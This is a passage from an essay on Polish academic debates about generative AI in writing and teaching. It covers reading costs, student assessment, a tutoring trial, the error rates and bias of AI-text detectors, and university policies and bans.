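Michał Wróblewski had offered a similar reading of the Polish scandal two months earlier, in *Sztuczna inteligencja i lęki akademii* ("Artificial intelligence and the fears of academia", 2026). He calls the report compromising and the reaction exaggerated, and suggests that the reaction may express a fear of a future in which individual authorship is obsolete and knowledge no longer brings social status. This explains the anger better than disgust does, at least among academics. But Sebastian Meitz, who publicised the errors, works at a think tank, and much of the other criticism came from journalists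 and opposition politicians. They had more ordinary reasons to pursue a government appointee. Even if some critics were afraid for their status, the report was still wrong about the location of Katowice, which is in the south.

### Cheap to write, as slow as ever to read

The most persuasive part of the essay is about the effort of writing and reading. Generating a paragraph costs a fraction of a grosz, the Polish penny, while reading it takes as long as it always did. When writing took more effort than reading, authors had a reason to decide for themselves what was worth sending out. Now editors, reviewers and ordinary readers have to spend their own time filtering what they receive.

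Suppose an editor receives 100 manuscripts, of which 20 are publishable. She reads five for each one she can publish. If writing becomes easier and another 200 arrive, only 10 of them publishable, she has to read 300 manuscripts to find 30. She has more good work to publish than before, but she now has to read ten manuscripts to find each publishable one.

This harm is real, and it weakens the charge of moral panic. One sloppy report does little damage, but a reader who gets angry about it may be reacting to the fifty like it that she has already read.

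It also makes it harder to ignore whether the author used AI. An editor who can't read everything needs a quick way to choose, and refusing AI-written work is a crude one, if she can tell which texts those are. Jemielniak thinks that AI detectors have improved a lot but remain in an arms race with the models. He says that the time and effort of reading explain why *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* ban AI in producing articles or allow it only within narrow limits. His argument holds for a text that someone has already read and can check. Before that point, the tool can matter, and an honest author who declares AI use may lose readers who would have liked the text, while an author who keeps quiet gets a fair reading.

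## Does his argument hold for student assignments?

Jemielniak is not known to have said in 2026 how universities should treat students who write with AI. His December essay, *Czart zwany chatem* (2026), is about scholars and published writers. It comes closest to coursework when he writes that the first AI detectors wrongly flagged essays by people writing in English as a second language on a massive scale. Lecturers who want to mark by his three questions (whether the author used AI, whether the result is good, and whether the author kept to the rules and told the truth) have to extend the argument themselves, and the question about quality does not carry over to student assignments.

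### What an essay is evidence of

A lecturer who sets an essay to test students' understanding of the subject relies on the fact that a good essay used to be hard to write without that understanding.

Suppose half of a lecturer's students understand the subject. Before chatbots, say, 80% of those students wrote a good essay, and so did 10% of the others. A good essay then came from someone who understood the subject 89% of the time. If chatbots raise the two figures to 95% and 85%, the 89% falls to 53%, and the lecturer learns almost nothing from a good essay about whether the student understands the subject.

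Jemielniak plays down the question of AI use in published work, but it therefore matters again for assignments, where the more detailed question is which parts of the work the student did. The problem goes well beyond essays. GRYOnline.pl's *Prace domowe tracą sens w świecie AI* reports a warning from experts at MIT that AI can do almost any academic assignment, so universities have to change how they examine students.

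The question about honesty applies best to student assignments. A student who promises to work alone and then uses a chatbot has broken her word, however good the essay is. But honesty resolves less in a student's case than in a novelist's. If a student follows Kozminski University's marking rule and truthfully marks every paragraph, the lecturer still doesn't know whether she understands the subject.

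His condition that the author stay "at the helm" is also harder for students to meet. Olga Tokarczuk had won a Nobel Prize before she talked over her plots with a language model, and she can tell a good idea from a dull one. A first-year student is taking the course to learn that kind of judgement.

Some coursework is closer to a published text. When a team of students builds a website for a real charity, the charity needs a good website, and the lecturer can reasonably mark how well the team directed its AI tools. A course on AI literacy could work the same way.

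Jemielniak's test for novels is whether an AI subscription could supply the same thing, and that question is awkward for degrees too. Forum Akademickie's *Czy AI przywróci sens akademii?* (2026) suggests that by the time students graduate, some of the skills that universities certified with credit points may be available through a monthly subscription. That is a good reason to change what a course teaches, but students still need to learn the basics, because someone who has never analysed a company's accounts will struggle to notice when a chatbot has analysed them badly.

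### The illusion of competence

Paweł Pyrka, who is responsible for digital innovation in education at SWPS University, warns that work made with AI can create an "illusion of competence" (interview in Rzeczpospolita, *Ekspert o świetnej pracy pisemnej studenta*, October 2026). Universities therefore have to rethink how they check what students know and can do.

His main remedy is to keep people in control of the thinking. SWPS's policy includes a "principle of cognitive and creative integrity", which bars people from delegating work they should be responsible for as creators and thinkers. AI may do calculations or analyse a large data set, but a person has to interpret the results. Claims and comments on sources should also come from a person. Pyrka is strictest about the humanities and social sciences, where he thinks writing a text is part of thinking it through. He also wants universities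 to teach students to examine AI output critically, though he calls "critical thinking" a buzzword.

Pyrka rejects research articles generated entirely by AI, even if a person takes responsibility for the content. Yet such an article could pass every test that Jemielniak proposes for science, including replication. Jemielniak has the better argument about research, since a correct result is useful to readers whoever wrote the text. But Pyrka's argument is stronger for coursework, because students are supposed to do the thinking themselves and no reader needs the finished paper.

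A conscientious student can use Pyrka's principle to decide what to do herself, but her lecturer can't use it to check whether she did it. Pyrka admits that the border between independent and dependent work is blurred. A person who mainly wants to finish a text quickly may not even notice how little of it is hers, so the illusion can fool the student as well as the teacher.

### Practice with a chatbot, and an exam without one

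In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between assisted and unassisted work through a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty ordinary classes in grades nine to eleven had four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

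One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like standard ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Afterwards all three groups took an exam without AI.

| Group | Marks in practice | Marks in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | Baseline | Baseline |
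| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If the textbook group had averaged 60 points in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch". The GPT Tutor result is just as important for assessment. Pupils with GPT Tutor did far better than the textbook group in practice but no better in the exam, so a teacher who graded the practice sessions would have ranked them far above classmates who had learned as much. The safer chatbot prevented most of the harm, but assisted work still wasn't a good measure of learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, pupils who used AI, even the strong ones, also overestimated how much they were learning.

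This mostly fits Jemielniak's 2022 argument that learners lack motivation rather than access to knowledge. GPT Base gave pupils an explanation of any problem on request, and they learned less. But he also expected the presence of a teacher and classmates to supply much of the missing motivation. These pupils were in their usual classrooms, and many still let the chatbot do the work. A teacher can get pupils to start an exercise without getting them to think about it. The trial had no group studying at home, so it can't show whether the classroom helped.

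It also exposes a weakness in InstaLing's marks for days of practice, which work only if pupils recall the words themselves. A pupil who has a chatbot fill in the gaps could practise five days a week, get the top suggested mark and remember very little.

The trial covered school mathematics, and its results may not apply to university essays. GPT-4 also made mistakes that newer models rarely make at this level, so the size of the effect could well have changed.

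More recent evidence addresses motivation directly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved people's results while they had it, but without it they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers, so they miss the experience of working through something difficult. If Liu is right, an ordinary chatbot reduces the motivation that Jemielniak thinks education is short of.

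The design of the tool seems to matter a great deal, though. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for socially disadvantaged students, found that AI could help students regulate their own learning, but called for longer follow-up. The system was not allowed to give answers and focused on strategy and reflection. This result and the GPT Tutor result both fit Jemielniak's 2022 position that technology should supplement a teacher. A lecturer who agreed with him could let students practise with a restricted tutor and grade them on something they do without it.

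### When a detector accuses a student

Kozminski and many other universities also check written work with AI detectors. Jemielniak claims that early detectors misjudged second-language writers but that newer detectors do much better.

The first half is well founded. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people with smaller vocabularies write more predictably.

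There is good evidence for the second half when it comes to detectors in general. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, made almost no mistakes in either direction, even on text that had been through a "humaniser", a tool that disguises machine prose. It was the only one that could keep false alarms to 0.5% and still catch machine text reliably. But the human texts in the study were things like news articles, reviews and novels, so "much better" is a fair description of the best commercial product but less certain to hold for a Polish student writing in English.

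Pyrka is more sceptical. He says that a rule tying consequences to a detector's percentage would make no sense, because detectors aren't as capable as people imagine. naTemat's *Szkoły nie są bezradne wobec AI* likewise warns that detectors give no certainty and that a teacher can almost never prove that AI wrote an answer. Neither gives error rates, so they don't refute the 2025 test. But their point about proof is reasonable, and a worked example makes it clearer.

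Suppose 200 students hand in essays and 60 of the essays are machine-written. The detector catches 90% of those, or 54. How many of the 140 honest students it wrongly flags depends on its false-alarm rate.

| False alarms | Honest students accused | Machine-written essays caught | Accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7 | 54 | 1% |
| 2% | 2.8 | 54 | 5% |
| 20% | 28 | 54 | 34% |
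| 61% | 85 | 54 | 61% |

A detector might have a false alarm rate of 2% for native speakers and 20% for second-language writers. If both groups cheat equally often, one in 20 accusations against native speakers could be wrong, compared with one in three against second-language writers. The average false alarm rate for the whole class would not show this difference.

The share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how many students cheat. If only 10 of the 200 essays are machine-written, the same detector catches nine of them. With a 2% false alarm rate, it also flags about four honest students, so about 30% of the accusations are wrong. Random checks like Kozminski's reduce the number of students wrongly accused, because the lecturer tests fewer essays, but they don't make any single accusation more reliable.

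A university that relies on detection will tend to catch students who are careless or have less money, so the 10% of essays that a detector misses are unlikely to be random either. Jemielniak writes that readers can recognise only lazy AI prose, since carefully polished AI prose sounds "more human than human". Pyrka adds that students with more money can buy better tools.

Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote the words. A student who took her whole argument from a chatbot but put it in her own words would not be flagged. When an essay is flagged, the lecturer can talk to the student about it, and that conversation is much better evidence of what the student understands.

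### If only hiding it is wrong

At the opening of the academic year in October 2026, Robert Olkiewicz, the rector of the University of Wrocław, said that using AI is no disgrace but hiding it deserves blame (Nauka w Polsce, *Wrocław/ Rektor UWr*, 2026). This sounds very much like Jemielniak, who also treats honesty as separate from the use of the tool.

Taken alone, the slogan would let a student declare a wholly generated thesis and pass, which Olkiewicz doesn't accept. In the same speech he said that AI may make studying easier but must never do a person's work for them. He said the university checks students' independence in several ways and at different stages, mainly through the supervisor's work with the student. A supervisor who has seen an outline, a bad first draft and the student's response to criticism knows a good deal about who did the thinking. This supervision takes far more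 of her time than running a detector, and the time needed to read AI text is already Jemielniak's best explanation for why people resent it.

Jemielniak could adopt this whole position. He judges honesty by whether the author kept to the agreed rules, so somebody has to agree on them first. Rzeczpospolita notes that Poland's science ministry isn't preparing national rules, so universities write their own, and practice still varies between lecturers. In a student survey by Politechnika Gdańska, a technical university, 71.2% of respondents saw the staff as divided, with some lecturers integrating AI and others banning it. They wanted clear rules, and to learn responsible use instead of facing bans. When one master's student asked how to solve a problem, the lecturer typed her question into ChatGPT and told her to follow the answer. It would be hard to convince her that using the same tool for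 her report was dishonest unless the course rules clearly banned it.

### The case for a ban

Maja Korica, a professor of strategic management at IESEG in Paris, teaches final-year undergraduates, who discuss questions such as whether a company can responsibly replace its workers with chatbots. She told them that they didn't need AI, and kept saying that she wanted their own thoughts and didn't care about perfect grammar. Many used a chatbot anyway, both in group exercises and in essays at home. In Korica (2025), *As a teacher of responsible business, I’m banning GenAI in my classroom*, she describes how a group with 20 minutes for a discussion is tempted to paste in a chatbot's answer and do something else for the remaining 17.

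She objects that the students don't learn, and says that cheating isn't the issue. Jemielniak's three questions don't cover this objection, because a group could disclose the chatbot and submit a good answer without having had the discussion. She doesn't blame the students, who are tired, in debt and worried about their careers. She has gone back to in-person essay exams and handwritten summaries of discussions held with computers closed, which she admits is less efficient.

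His best reply to Korica comes from 2022 and largely agrees with her. If learning depends on other people keeping students at tasks they would rather avoid, a seminar without laptops is a sensible place to learn. He could add that a ban in one course needn't become a ban across a degree. Korica partly allows for this, since she thinks ChatGPT may matter less when a teacher is checking basic financial concepts. Graduates will work with these tools, so they need to practise somewhere with a teacher who can point out the tools' mistakes.

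Her other reason is that it is irresponsible for a course on responsible business to normalise products whose makers she accuses of cheap extraction and reckless scaling. He has less of an answer to this, because judging the text and the author's honesty can't settle whether a university should support the company behind the tool.

### Who controls what universities know

In *The Transformation of Epistemic Agency and Governance in Higher Education*, Lindebaum, Nolan and colleagues (2026) turn that worry into a theory about the whole system. They start from Wilhelm von Humboldt's 19th-century ideal of a university where professors and students create knowledge together, free from commercial pressure, though they admit that universities rarely lived up to it. They argue that language models shift control over knowledge to the technology companies that own them, and that academics and students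 then become "epistemic consumers", who check or pass on knowledge they no longer make.

They describe two ways this happens. First, the tools' output draws on what people have already written down, neglects the tacit knowledge that comes from experience, and makes thinking more uniform over time. Second, users become less able to think for themselves. Universities adopt the tools without being forced to, because they trust the companies' authority. By this reasoning, Kozminski's advice to use ChatGPT in class helps make the companies' power look legitimate, and so does the 2025 guide to academic writing with AI that Jemielniak co-wrote.

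Jemielniak shares some of the concern. In 2022 he feared that schools would end up dependent on American or Chinese platforms, and in their 2023 book he and Przegalińska distinguished access to a model from influence over it. He could answer that universities should run open models themselves and build European alternatives, which would weaken the companies' control. He could also point out that Lindebaum and colleagues analyse the politics but don't measure how much control has moved. A historian who uses a chatbot to translate archival letters still produces knowledge that no company had.

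But open models wouldn't stop students from relying on the output, and his three questions apply to only one text and one author at a time. Two hundred students could each disclose their use of AI, check every fact and submit a sound essay, and still all make roughly the same argument. A lecturer would find nothing wrong with any single essay and would notice the similarity only after reading many of them.
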